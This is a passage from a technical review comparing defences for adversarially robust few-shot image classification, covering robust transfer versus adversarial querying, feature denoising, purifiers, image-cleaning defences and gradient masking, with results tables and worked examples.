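For example, suppose an input has two features with means 1 and 0.2 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The second feature is more reliable because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the best clean classifier gives it 20 times the weight of the first. This classifier labels 98.7% of clean inputs correctly. Now suppose an attacker can shift each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.28. This is more than the second feature's mean, so the attacker can usually reverse that feature's sign, and the classifier's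 accuracy falls to about 40%. For shifts of this size, the formulas give a τ of about 0.25, and the best robust classifier weights the two features nearly equally. It labels about 79% of inputs correctly under attack, but only 88% of clean inputs.

More data would not close this ten-point gap on clean inputs, because both classifiers already use the exact distributions. The robust classifier has to rely less on a feature that is accurate but easy to change. Kumano also proved that robust prediction needs more labelled examples than ordinary prediction for each to come equally close to its own lowest possible error, which is a further difficulty for few-shot learners.

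## Is training on sampled tasks better than reusing a robust feature extractor?

Robust transfer is a simpler alternative to AQ. It applies ordinary adversarial training to all the training classes at once, so on Mini-ImageNet the network learns to sort attacked images into 64 fixed classes. The trainer then discards the output layer and freezes the backbone. For each test task, the user fits a new head to the clean support images.

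Each approach has a plausible advantage. AQ trains the backbone for how it is used at test time, supplying features to a head fitted to a few images. Robust transfer trains it to separate every attacked image from 63 other classes, compared with four in a 5-way task. Theory also gives a reason to expect robustness to carry over to new classes. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* bounds the extra error under attack on a new task, assuming that a simple linear head on the same features works for both the new task and the training tasks.

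### Three teams, three rankings

Goldblum and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same backbones and heads. For the reused extractor, they trained each learner's backbone on all the training classes with 7-step PGD, then fitted that learner's usual head. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, R2-D2 reached 25.33% robust accuracy with the reused extractor and 31.52% with adversarial querying (AQ), which trains on sampled tasks. Robust accuracy was also five to six points higher with AQ for MAML, ProtoNet and MetaOptNet.

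Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, found the opposite. Their plain baseline, an adversarially trained ResNet-12 with a prototype-based head, reached 47.41% robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, compared with 30.80% for their own run of AQ. In a third comparison, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, found the two approaches almost exactly tied.

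All three teams tested a ResNet-12 on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Team | Head used for robust transfer | Robust transfer, natural / robust | AQ, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Support vector machine | 50.23% / 22.45% | 60.71% / 28.08% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | Linear classifier | 65.83% / 35.29% | 69.69% / 35.55% |
| Dong and colleagues | Prototypes | 60.65% / 47.41% | 64.47% / 30.80% |

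The teams' robust accuracy results differ by about 7 points for AQ and 25 points for robust transfer, so the teams disagree mainly about how well robust transfer works. Dong and colleagues obtained a higher robust accuracy with AQ than its inventors did on the same type of network, so a weak rerun of AQ does not explain the reversal.

### Backbone size and attack strength

Every row of the table uses a ResNet-12, so backbone size does not explain the reversal either, though it may affect the size of the gap. Dong and colleagues' full method leads AQ by 37.95% to 28.16% with a four-layer backbone, and by about 20 points with ResNet-12. But the full method includes several additions to ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues report the plain baseline only for ResNet-12, so their results do not show how it compares with AQ on a small network.

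The type of network can matter more than its size. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested two DenseNets, which feed each layer the outputs of many earlier layers. AQ reached only 17.77% and 16.69% robust accuracy on them, less than always giving the same answer would score, while robust transfer with a linear head reached 27.89% and 27.11%. On a large WideResNet, AQ did better than robust transfer, with 33.62% against 32.29%. Training times on that network were similar, at about 100 hours for AQ and 90 for robust transfer.

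The attack settings were also nominally the same, but a single run of PGD can overestimate the robustness of some models more than others. When Goldblum and colleagues restarted PGD from 20 random points, the robust accuracy of their transferred R2-D2 fell from 25.33% to 19.75%, while that of AQ fell by only about one percentage point.

Dong and colleagues' baseline could be similarly overrated, but a later test makes this unlikely to explain their whole lead. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) tested the full 2022 method with AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. The method kept 47.59% accuracy, compared with 25.72% for AQ. The two papers share two authors, so this is not an independent check.

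One of the 2022 figures looks unreliable. R-MAML with a ResNet-12 scored 44.75% under one-step FGSM and 45.78% under 20-step PGD, although PGD should lower the score at least as much. Under AutoAttack, R-MAML scored only 36.12%.

### How much depends on the head

Subramanya and Pirsiavash kept an adversarially trained ResNet-18 frozen and changed only the head. Their own head, the calibrated nearest centroid, is a variant of prototypes. It addresses the problem that a prototype based on one or a few images may lie far from the true centre of its class. The features of each support image, z, are averaged with the centres of the m training classes nearest to it:

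μ = (z + c₁ + … + c_m) / (m + 1)

With m = 2, a support image at (2, 1) whose nearest training-class centres are (1, 2) and (3, 3) gives the centroid (2, 2), the average of the three points. Each training-class centre is an average over hundreds of images, so it is much less noisy than a single support image. With several shots, the method computes one centroid per support image and averages them. It assigns a query to the class whose centroid has the direction most similar to the query's.

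On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, this head reached 30.42% robust accuracy, compared with 27.96% for a linear classifier on the same backbone. A third head, distribution calibration, estimates how each new class's features vary, draws many artificial feature vectors from that distribution, and fits a logistic regression to them. It reached only 13.97% robust accuracy, although natural accuracy was about 58% to 59% with all three heads. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the artificial vectors hurt robustness because they resemble only clean images and the classifier fits them too closely.

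The choice of head can therefore halve the robust accuracy of a frozen backbone. That choice could explain some of Goldblum and colleagues' poor results with robust transfer, but no one has tested their heads on Dong and colleagues' backbone. Using prototypes is not always enough, since Goldblum and colleagues also tried them on ProtoNet's adversarially trained four-layer backbone and got only 22.31%.

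Refitting more than the head lowers robust accuracy. When Subramanya and Pirsiavash also refitted the last of ResNet-18's four blocks to the clean support images, robust accuracy fell from 30.6% to 28.33%. Refitting the last two blocks lowered it to 25.72%.

### How much depends on the training recipe

Goldblum and colleagues' transferred ResNet-12 labelled only 50.23% of clean queries correctly, 10 to 16 points fewer than in the later studies, and was also the least robust of the three. A poorly trained backbone, a head that did not suit it, or both are more likely to explain this than a different balance between natural and robust accuracy, which should have made one of the two figures higher than in the later studies. Goldblum and colleagues did not search for good training settings.

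Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured the effect of one part of the recipe, weight averaging. During training they kept a second copy of the backbone's weights and updated it after every step:

θ_avg ← 0.999 θ_avg + 0.001 θ

At test time they used this smoother copy. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-18, it changed the ranking:

| Training and head | Robust, without averaging | Robust, with averaging |
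|---|---|---|
| AQ | 32.18% | 31.37% |
| Robust transfer, linear classifier | 27.96% | 30.63% |
| Robust transfer, calibrated centroids | 30.42% | 33.41% |

Without weight averaging, AQ beats robust transfer with either head. With weight averaging, robust transfer beats AQ if it uses calibrated centroids, but remains slightly behind with the linear classifier. A researcher could therefore report either approach as the winner, depending on the choice of head and whether weights are averaged.

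Neither change is large enough to explain Dong and colleagues' 47.41%. Their plain baseline is 12 points more robust than Subramanya and Pirsiavash's linear baseline on the same type of network, although it is five points less accurate on clean images. PGD lowers the plain baseline's accuracy by 13 points and the linear baseline's by more than 30. The teams used different learning rates, training lengths and heads, and no published experiment shows which of these differences matter. Running each team's attack on the other team's trained network would show whether the networks or the measurements differ.

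### Comparisons within one team

The cleanest evidence comes from Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, who trained the same networks in both ways. Their task learner classifies queries by the nearest prototype, and their class learner sorts images into all the training classes. Both use a TRADES-style loss, so clean images count as well as attacked ones. These are the results on CIFAR-FS under AutoAttack at 8/255:

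| Backbone | Training | 1-shot, natural / robust | 5-shot, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Sampled tasks | 49.97% / 30.88% | 68.57% / 45.65% |
| ResNet-18 | All classes | 47.37% / 32.17% | 66.15% / 48.81% |
| ResNet-34 | Sampled tasks | 52.19% / 34.03% | 72.44% / 49.85% |
| ResNet-34 | All classes | 50.07% / 36.71% | 69.92% / 53.61% |

Training on all classes raises robust accuracy by one to four points and lowers natural accuracy by two to three. These differences are much smaller than the plain baseline's 17-point lead over AQ in the 2022 paper, so most of that lead probably comes from something other than the choice between training on sampled tasks and training on all classes.

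The same team found further support for this conclusion when they retrained the method of Li and colleagues, which also learns from sampled tasks but keeps clean queries in the loss. With a ResNet-12 on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, it reached 50.83% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the full 2022 method's 50.71%. So training on tasks does not by itself prevent high robust accuracy.

AQ's loss uses only attacked queries, which may limit its performance, but the evidence is mixed. When Goldblum and colleagues trained R2-D2 with a TRADES loss, its robust accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

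Subramanya and Pirsiavash also compared robust transfer with R-MAML at R-MAML's perturbation budget of 2/255. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet with a four-layer network, a linear head on an adversarially trained backbone reached 28.76% robust accuracy, while the best version of R-MAML reached 26.81%. With a ResNet-18, the gap widened, with robust transfer at 29.30% and R-MAML at 21.47%. R-MAML refits the whole network to each task, so this comparison mixes the effect of training on tasks with the effect of refitting more layers.

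The longer version of their work, *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, extends the comparison with AQ to two more datasets. On 5-shot tasks from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, AQ and the linear head tied at about 37% robust accuracy, and calibrated centroids reached 44.33%. On TieredImageNet, which has 351 training classes, AQ beat the linear head by 43.73% to 40.30%, and calibrated centroids were slightly ahead of both at 44.64%. In Subramanya and Pirsiavash's tests at 8/255, a plain linear head clearly beats AQ only on the DenseNets, and elsewhere robust transfer needs a better head to lead. At 2/255, the linear head was enough to beat AQ, by 28.76% to 24.9% with the four-layer network and by 29.30% to 20.05% with the ResNet-18.

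### Two additions to ordinary adversarial training

Dong and colleagues added two components to the training of their baseline. The first is a small classifier that receives an image's features and predicts whether the image is clean or attacked. Its loss for each pair of copies is

−log p(clean | features of x) − log p(attacked | features of x + δ)

and its gradient also updates the backbone. This rewards features that reveal the attack, whereas Li and colleagues' feature term penalises differences between the features of the two copies. Dong and colleagues want the features to change in a consistent way when an attacker perturbs the image, a property called equivariance.

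The second component gives more weight to training images that are easier to attack. For each image, the trainer records t, the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction, and v, the amount by which the attack raises the loss. The weight is

w = 0.5 · (1 + tanh(4 − 10t/T)) / 2 + 0.5 · v / v_max

where T is the total number of steps, seven in their experiments, and v_max is the largest rise in the batch. An image that gives way after one step and has the largest rise gets a weight of nearly 1. One that gives way after three steps with half the largest rise gets 0.43, and one that holds out until the fifth step with a fifth of the largest rise gets 0.10. The rise in loss distinguishes between images that give way after the same number of steps.

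The full method also includes a feature purifier, which filters the backbone's output. In the ablation on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, adding any one of the three components raised robust accuracy from 47.41% to between 48.32% and 48.78%. Any two together gave between 49.22% and 50.09%, and all three gave 50.71%. Natural accuracy rose from 60.65% to 64.60%. The three components add only about three points of robust accuracy, so ordinary adversarial training accounts for most of the lead over AQ.

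### Training on tasks and classes together

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues argue that the task learner and the class learner have complementary strengths. In a visualisation of their features, the task learner often split a class into several clusters that overlapped with other classes, while the class learner produced more distinct clusters. In their tests, the two learners' robust accuracy also changed differently as the attack budget grew. Their method, called RESISTANCE, trains both learners on the same images and combines their weights into a third network:

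θ_u ← 0.99 θ_u + 0.01 · (θ_s + θ_c) / 2

Here θ_s and θ_c are the backbone weights of the task learner and the class learner. From the 40th epoch on, the trainer resets both learners to θ_u every ten updates to keep their weights close enough for averaging to work. At test time, the user keeps only the combined network and fits a logistic regression to the support features.

Two further steps coordinate the learners. One starts every attack on a given class from a shared perturbation, which the trainer adjusts to disturb the features of all three networks. The other slows whichever learner is currently more robust. If an attack changes the class learner's predictions twice as much as the task learner's, the task learner's learning rate drops by a third until that ratio changes.

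On 5-shot CIFAR-FS with a ResNet-12, the class learner alone had 45.84% accuracy under AutoAttack. Combining the two learners raised this to 53.07%, and adding the coordinating steps raised it to 58.76%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 60.22% to 74.83%.

Weight averaging might explain some of the improvement, because the combined network is a running average. In a control experiment, combining two class learners gave 51.17%, about five points more than one alone, and combining two task learners gave 46.33%. Combining one of each gave 58.76%, so the difference between the learners also matters.

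On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, the gain over the 2022 method is smaller, about three points under PGD or AutoAttack and four on clean images. Training takes 16.9 hours instead of 10.7. Training with the noisy one-step attack of de Jorge and colleagues takes only 5.3 hours and loses less than half a point on either measure.

### New image domains

Test classes normally come from the same dataset as the training classes, so the images look broadly alike. Dong and colleagues also trained ResNet-12 models on Mini-ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-FS, and the reverse. They left out the purifier, which works only with features of a fixed size. These are the 5-shot results under PGD:

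| Method | Mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS, natural / robust | CIFAR-FS to Mini-ImageNet, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| AQ | 61.05% / 37.33% | 52.91% / 18.81% |
| R-MAML | 45.34% / 14.99% | 36.60% / 25.83% |
| 2022 method without the clean-or-attacked classifier | 61.53% / 46.85% | 52.56% / 35.11% |
| 2022 method with it | 61.76% / 52.72% | 53.72% / 40.40% |

The clean-or-attacked classifier adds five to six points of robust accuracy here, but less than two on new classes from the same dataset. Dong and colleagues suggest that meta-training on many tasks from one domain overfits to that domain and so weakens robustness on others.

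Natural accuracy gives little support to this explanation. Overfitting to the source images should also hurt recognition of clean images, but AQ labels clean images from the new domain almost as well as the 2022 method does. Training on tasks also cannot be the only cause, because AQ and R-MAML both do it, yet AQ is far ahead of R-MAML in one direction and behind it in the other.

Comparing each method with the same method trained on the target dataset makes its loss of robustness easier to judge. This comparison also accounts for attacks at 8/255 doing less damage on the smaller images of CIFAR-FS. Each cell in the table below gives robust accuracy after the change of domain, followed by robust accuracy without it.

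| Method | Tested on CIFAR-FS | Tested on Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AQ | 37.33% / 44.01% | 18.81% / 30.80% |
| R-MAML | 14.99% / 34.77% | 25.83% / 45.78% |
| 2022 method, as first reported | 52.72% / 52.66% | 40.40% / 50.71% |
| 2022 method, as reported in 2024 | 45.17% / 52.66% | 33.19% / 50.71% |
| RESISTANCE | 53.42% / 61.61% | 39.19% / 53.84% |

The case for overfitting looks fairly strong with the 2022 figures but weaker with those from 2024. In the 2022 figures, robust transfer keeps all of its robust accuracy when moved to CIFAR-FS and 80% when moved to Mini-ImageNet, while AQ keeps 85% and 61%. In 2024, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues reported figures for robust transfer that are more than seven points lower in both directions. With these, it keeps 86% and 65%, nearly the same shares as AQ. It remains more robust than AQ in the new domain mainly because it was more robust to begin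 with.

Methods that train on tasks can also transfer well. RESISTANCE, which uses sampled tasks for half of its training, keeps 87% and 73%. In *Few-Shot Transferable Robust Representation Learning via Bilevel Attacks*, Kim, Ha and Hwang (2022) proposed a form of meta-learning designed for unseen domains. The paper's later version, *Learning Transferable Adversarial Robust Representations via Multi-view Consistency*, trains two encoders to represent differently altered copies of the same image consistently.

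In the 2024 tests, Kim and colleagues' method reached 46.24% robust accuracy when transferred from Mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS, one point more than the 2022 robust-transfer method. In the other direction it reached 29.27%, four points less than the robust-transfer method but ten points more than AQ. R-MAML loses a lot of robustness in new domains, but not every method trained on tasks does.

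## Can the perturbation be removed from the features or the image?

Adversarial training makes a backbone less sensitive to perturbations. A defender could instead try to remove the perturbation from the image or from the features that the backbone computes. Cleaning the image is attractive because the defender could keep an ordinary, accurate few-shot classifier unchanged and skip adversarial training. Methods that clean features are used alongside adversarial training, not as a replacement for it.

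### Why the perturbation looks like noise in the features

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Xie, Wu and colleagues compared the feature maps of clean and attacked images inside a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A feature map records how strongly the network responds to one learned pattern at each position in the image. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, the strong responses were mainly in the informative parts. After an attack that changed each pixel by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels, strong responses also appeared across irrelevant regions, and the network labelled the clock a space heater.

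The budget limits changes to the pixels but not to the features. Matching the perturbation's signs to those of the weights, as FGSM does, also works on units inside the network. A first-layer unit that sums 27 pixel values, from a 3×3 patch in three colours, can move about five times as far as under random noise (√27 ≈ 5.2). In a network with 64 channels, a unit in the next layer sums 576 values, and the factor can reach 24. One perturbation cannot match every unit's weights at once, but the distortion still tends to grow from layer to layer.

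Xie and colleagues could easily see this noise but found it hard to measure. Adding a denoising block and retraining the network changes the scale of all its features, so noise levels cannot be compared directly between the networks with and without the block. The evidence that the block removes noise is therefore visual, and the case for using it depends on the network's accuracy under attack.

### How the denoising block works

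The block takes a feature map and returns one of the same size. It has three parts: a filter, a 1×1 convolution and a skip connection. The most successful filter was non-local means, which replaces the feature vector at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

y_i = (1/C) Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

Here x_j is the feature vector at position j, f measures how similar two vectors are, and C is a normalising constant. In the best version, f(x_i, x_j) = exp(θ(x_i)ᵀφ(x_j)/√d), where θ and φ are learned linear maps, d is the number of channels, and C is the sum of the weights f(x_i, x_j) over j. This is the same calculation as self-attention in a transformer. The filter relies on repetition within an image. For example, patches of sky resemble each other, so averaging their features reduces the differences between them while keeping what they share.

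For example, suppose a 4×4 feature map has two channels, one that responds to an object and one to background. The object fills the 2×2 block in the top left corner, where the features are (2, 0). The features at the other 12 positions are (0, 2). An attack adds a false object response of 1 at the background position diagonally next to the object, which changes the features there from (0, 2) to (1, 2). Suppose also that the learned maps make the weight between positions i and j exp(x_iᵀx_j).

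At the attacked position, each of the four object positions gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, each of the 11 clean background positions gets e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the position itself gets e⁵ ≈ 148.4. The weighted average of the object channel is

(4 × 7.4 × 2 + 148.4 × 1) / 778.5 ≈ 0.27

so the filter removes almost three quarters of the false response. At the object positions, the true response falls only from 2 to 1.88. A plain 3×3 average would reduce the false response to 0.33, but it would also halve the true response at the object's inner corner, from 2 to 1.

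The filter fails if the attack adds the same false response at all 12 background positions. Those positions then resemble each other as closely as before, and the average at each is 1.02, so none of the false response disappears. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for perturbations of this kind.

Any filter may also remove information that the classifier needs, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The other two parts of the block address this problem. The skip connection adds the original features back, and the 1×1 convolution multiplies the filtered features by a learned matrix W, which is the same at every position:

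output_i = x_i + W y_i

If W is zero, the block has no effect. If W triples the filtered features in the example, the output is 1.80 at the attacked position and 7.63 at the object positions, so the false response is less than a quarter as strong as the true one, compared with half before the block. Training therefore determines how much filtering the network uses at each layer.

The block needed both the skip connection and the 1×1 convolution. Without the skip connection, training failed altogether. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. The filter and skip connection alone were therefore worse than no block, since the same network without one kept 39.2% even after 2,000 steps.

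### What the block added on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues placed four blocks in a ResNet-152 and trained it on attacked images only, using 30-step PGD with a budget of 16/256. They then attacked it with gradients that passed through the blocks, and compared it with the same network trained in the same way without blocks:

| ResNet-152 on ImageNet | Natural | 10-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
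| Adversarial training alone | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training with four blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The previous best result under 10-step PGD was 27.9%, achieved with a different network and training method. Adversarial training of the ResNet-152 accounts for 24.6 points of the improvement, and the blocks add the remaining 3.2 points.

The blocks raised accuracy almost as much on clean images as on attacked ones. PGD with 2,000 steps lowered accuracy by 23.1 points without the blocks and by 22.7 points with them. If the blocks mainly removed the perturbation, they should have reduced this drop more. They may instead make an adversarially trained network a better classifier in general. They did not do this for networks with ordinary training, where they changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

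Extra weights alone do not explain the gain. A control block with the 1×1 convolution but no filter did worse against PGD than every version with a filter, including one that used a simple 3×3 average. Adding four ordinary residual blocks also helped, but less than any of the filters.

The attack pushed each image towards a wrong class chosen at random from the 1,000, which is usually harder for the attacker than pushing it towards the closest wrong class. The attacks in the few-shot tests have no such restriction, so these accuracies would probably be lower under them.

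The blocks also helped against attackers without access to the network. Xie and colleagues tested them on the five best attacks from the 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 46.4% with four non-local blocks and to 49.5% with a block after every residual block. Networks with filters that average only neighbouring positions reached at most 44.4%, about the same as the 44.1% with the control block. In the 2018 contest, an entry with non-local blocks throughout was 50.6% accurate against 48 unfamiliar attackers and won by about ten points. The entries differed in more than their filters, so that lead does not measure the effect of the blocks.

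### The negative result in few-shot learning

Goldblum and colleagues added the same kind of block to R2-D2 and trained it with AQ. They tried the block after various layers, and it worked best after the fourth. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 31.14% with the block and 31.52% without it, and natural accuracy was 57.68% with it and 57.87% without it.

A difference of 0.38 points is too small to show that the block does harm, because two training runs of the same network can differ a little. But it is evidence against a useful gain. On ImageNet, the blocks raised accuracy under 10-step PGD by about 6% relative to the network without them, and the same relative gain here would be nearly two points. The reported result is also the best of several placements, which should have favoured the block.

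Goldblum and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the network, since the successes on ImageNet came from very large ones. This is plausible. If distortion grows with each layer, less of it builds up in a four-layer backbone than in a 152-layer one, so a filter has less to remove. A small network may also lack the capacity to use the filtered features.

The test cannot confirm this explanation, because it differed from the ImageNet experiment in more than network size. The best few-shot version had one block instead of four, and on ImageNet, blocks throughout the network did better than four against the contest attacks. The images were smaller, the budget was half as large, and the learner had to recognise new classes with a ridge regression head. The reported results also cover only one learner on one dataset with five shots. Adding the blocks to the ResNet-12 of MetaOptNet, or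 to the WideResNet that Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained with AQ, would test the effect of size more directly.

### A purifier for the final features

The feature purifier of Dong and colleagues works at the end of the backbone instead of between its layers. It is a small network p that receives the final feature vector f(x) and returns a corrected one. Its training loss is

‖p(f(x)) − f(x)‖² + ‖p(f(x + δ)) − f(x)‖²

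averaged over the features and the training images. The second term rewards the purifier for turning the features of an attacked image back into those of the clean image. The first rewards it for leaving clean features unchanged, which matters because the user does not know which queries an attacker has altered and must purify them all.

In the earlier example with prototypes at (1, 1) and (4, 5), an attack moved a query of class A from (2.2, 2.8) to (2.44, 3.12), and the classifier chose B. If the purifier undoes three quarters of this shift and returns (2.26, 2.88), the squared distance is 5.12 to A and 7.52 to B, so the classifier again chooses A.

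However, a clean image of class B could also have the features (2.44, 3.12). The purifier has to give both images the same output, although their targets differ. If the two kinds of image are equally common, the output with the lowest squared error is halfway between the targets, at (2.32, 2.96). This point is closer to A, so the purifier would correct the attacked image but cause a mistake on the clean one. The purifier can help only to the extent that the backbone gives attacked images features that clean images rarely have.

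In practice, the gain was modest. Dong and colleagues added the purifier alone to a ResNet-12 with ordinary adversarial training and tested it on Mini-ImageNet:

| Training | 1-shot, natural / robust | 5-shot, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 40.59% / 29.13% | 60.65% / 47.41% |
| With the purifier | 41.95% / 31.24% | 62.02% / 48.75% |

With one shot, the purifier added 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 1.4 of natural accuracy. With five shots, it added about 1.4 points to each. Much of the benefit therefore appears on clean images too, as it did with the denoising blocks on ImageNet. Part of the benefit may come from a better backbone, because Dong and colleagues train the backbone and the purifier together on a combined loss.

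Dong and colleagues included the purifier in the attacked network, so its gain was at least measured against a PGD attack that could search for perturbations that survive purification.

Dong and colleagues could not include the purifier in their cross-domain tests because its input size is fixed, so its usefulness in a new image domain is unknown. If each of ResNet-12's four blocks halves the height and width, as is usual, an 84×84 image produces a 5×5 feature map and a 32×32 image produces a 2×2 map. A purifier that accepted both sizes might still fail, because it would have learned its corrections from the features of a different kind of image.

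### Cleaning the image before classification

DefenseGAN cleans an image by replacing it with a similar artificial one. It uses a generator G, a network trained to turn vectors of random numbers into realistic images. For each query x, the defence searches for the vector z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier. Because the generator is trained only on unaltered images, it should be able to reproduce the picture but not the perturbation.

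A super-resolution defence has the same aim. It smooths the image with a wavelet filter, which removes weak fine detail, and then enlarges it with a network trained to add realistic detail.

Goldblum and colleagues put each defence in front of an ordinary R2-D2 and compared them with AQ on 5-shot CIFAR-FS:

| Defence of R2-D2 | Natural | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| Super-resolution | 35.15% | 23.00% |
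| DefenseGAN | 35.15% | 28.05% |
| AQ | 69.25% | 44.80% |

Both cleaning methods removed much of what the classifier needed to recognise the object. R2-D2 with AQ labels more attacked images correctly than R2-D2 with either cleaning method labels clean images. The two cleaning methods have the same natural accuracy to two decimal places, which is unlikely for such different methods, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

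The comparison favoured the cleaning methods in one respect. The original DefenseGAN generator was too weak for CIFAR-FS, so Goldblum and colleagues used a stronger one and trained it on all the classes of CIFAR-100, including those in the test tasks. They trained the super-resolution network on all these classes too. In practice, a few-shot user would have only a few images of the new classes, far too few to train a generator. The robust accuracies may also be too high, since Goldblum and colleagues do not say whether they accounted for the cleaning step when running PGD.

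DefenseGAN had already failed in ordinary classification. Goldblum and colleagues cite successful attacks by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner and by Ilyas and colleagues. One weakness is its reliance on gradient masking. The search for z takes many steps, which are awkward to differentiate through. But G(z) resembles x, so an attacker can run the search as usual and then compute the gradient as if it had returned x unchanged.

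The generator is another weakness, because some of the images it can produce fool the classifier. An attacker can search over z for one of these that looks like the original photograph. DefenseGAN will return that image almost unchanged, because it is already an output of the generator.

Cleaning can fail even when the attacker cannot see the defence. The winner of the 2017 CAAD contest used a network that removes noise from pixels. Xie and colleagues tested it against that year's five best attacks, and it classified only 0.04% of images correctly under all five. Without the two most damaging attacks, the figure was still only 13.4%. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising withstood all five attacks on 43.1% of images.

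### Keeping only the low frequencies

*Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022) reports much better results from a simpler kind of cleaning. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. The method keeps the frequencies within a radius r of zero, discards the rest and converts the result back into an image. For a 32×32 image, r = 16 keeps 793 of the 1,024 frequencies, while r = 2 keeps nine and leaves a faint colour blur that 27 numbers can describe.

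An ordinary network classifies such blurred images poorly. Nayak and colleagues therefore train a teacher network on normal images, then train a copy of it to give similar outputs on filtered ones. Training begins mostly at r = 16 and moves towards r = 2 as the copy's accuracy passes a threshold. For a new task, they fine-tune the whole copy and classify each query by a weighted average of its outputs at every radius from 2 to 16.

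With a ResNet-12 on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, the method reached 79.79% natural accuracy and 75.93% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, PGD lowered accuracy only from 66.33% to 65.80%. Because the method uses no attacked images in training, the whole process took about 90 minutes on 1-shot CIFAR-FS, compared with more than seven and a half hours for AQ with R2-D2.

Part of the lead over AQ comes from an easier test, because the method also fine-tunes on the clean, unlabelled queries before the attacker perturbs them. A user whose queries arrive already perturbed would not have the clean versions. Nayak and colleagues also tested a version that does not fine-tune on the queries. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, it reached 73.91% natural accuracy and 61.82% under PGD. With one shot, leaving out the queries lowered accuracy under PGD from 60.55% to 41.55%. Under PGD, this version still beats AQ with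 R2-D2 by 17 points with five shots and 9 points with one.

### Did the attack take the filter into account?

Nayak and colleagues almost certainly did not test their defence against an attack that accounts for the filter, although they do not say so directly. They define an adversarial image as one that fools the network S, while the defended classifier averages S's outputs on filtered images. They give the attack's budget and step size but mention no gradient through the filter. It appears that the attack fooled the undefended network and the filter then removed most of the perturbation.

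The reported accuracies support this reading. AutoAttack counts a query as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as plain PGD. Here it consistently does less damage, as these results on CIFAR-FS show:

| Backbone | Shots | Natural | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 1 | 56.70% | 34.13% | 42.75% |
| Four-layer network | 5 | 72.53% | 51.33% | 58.60% |
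| ResNet-12 | 1 | 65.03% | 60.55% | 62.05% |
| ResNet-12 | 5 | 79.79% | 75.93% | 77.08% |
| WideResNet | 1 | 61.16% | 55.25% | 56.36% |
| WideResNet | 5 | 75.64% | 68.94% | 69.92% |

This pattern makes sense if both attacks were designed to fool the network without the filter. The result then depends on how much of each perturbation remains after filtering, which gives a stronger attack no particular advantage. The pattern would be surprising if the attacks had targeted the defended classifier.

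Most of the robustness also disappears when the filter keeps more frequencies. With five shots and r fixed at 16, accuracy was 78.81% on clean images but 3.46% under PGD. With r fixed at 2, it was 73.17% and 72.26%. The training therefore does little to make the network robust unless the filter discards nearly all frequencies.

Nayak and colleagues justify the filter with the finding that attacks contaminate mainly high frequencies, but their measure divides the change at each frequency by the clean image's strength there. Photographs contain little high-frequency energy, so even a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would look concentrated in the high ones.

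Attackers also do not have to use high frequencies. A perturbation of random pixel changes spreads evenly over the 1,024 frequencies, so a filter with r = 2 leaves only about 9% of its Euclidean length. But brightening every pixel by 8/255 stays within the same budget and passes through the filter unchanged. An attacker who differentiates through the filter would find smooth perturbations that also push the classifier towards a wrong label.

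Such an attack might still fail fairly often, because a 27-number image gives the attacker few directions in which to perturb it. The attack would be easy to test because the filter is linear, so the gradient with respect to the original image is the gradient with respect to the filtered image, passed through the same filter. Each PGD step would need 15 passes through the network, one for each radius from 2 to 16.

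## Do the defences hold under stronger and adaptive attacks?

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Most figures for few-shot defences come from a single run of 20-step PGD, which may miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find, especially when the defence interferes with the gradients PGD follows.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it makes the gradient of the loss zero, random or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. Gradient attacks then fail, and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

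Scaling up the features of a ProtoNet can do this. In the earlier example with two prototypes, a query of class A had squared distances of 4.68 to prototype A and 8.08 to prototype B. Multiplying all the features by 10 raises these to 468 and 808. The classifier still picks A, and the same small change to the pixels would still make it pick B. But the probability of B is now about e⁻³⁴⁰, or 10⁻¹⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged, PGD stays at its starting point, and the classifier would look robust on this query.

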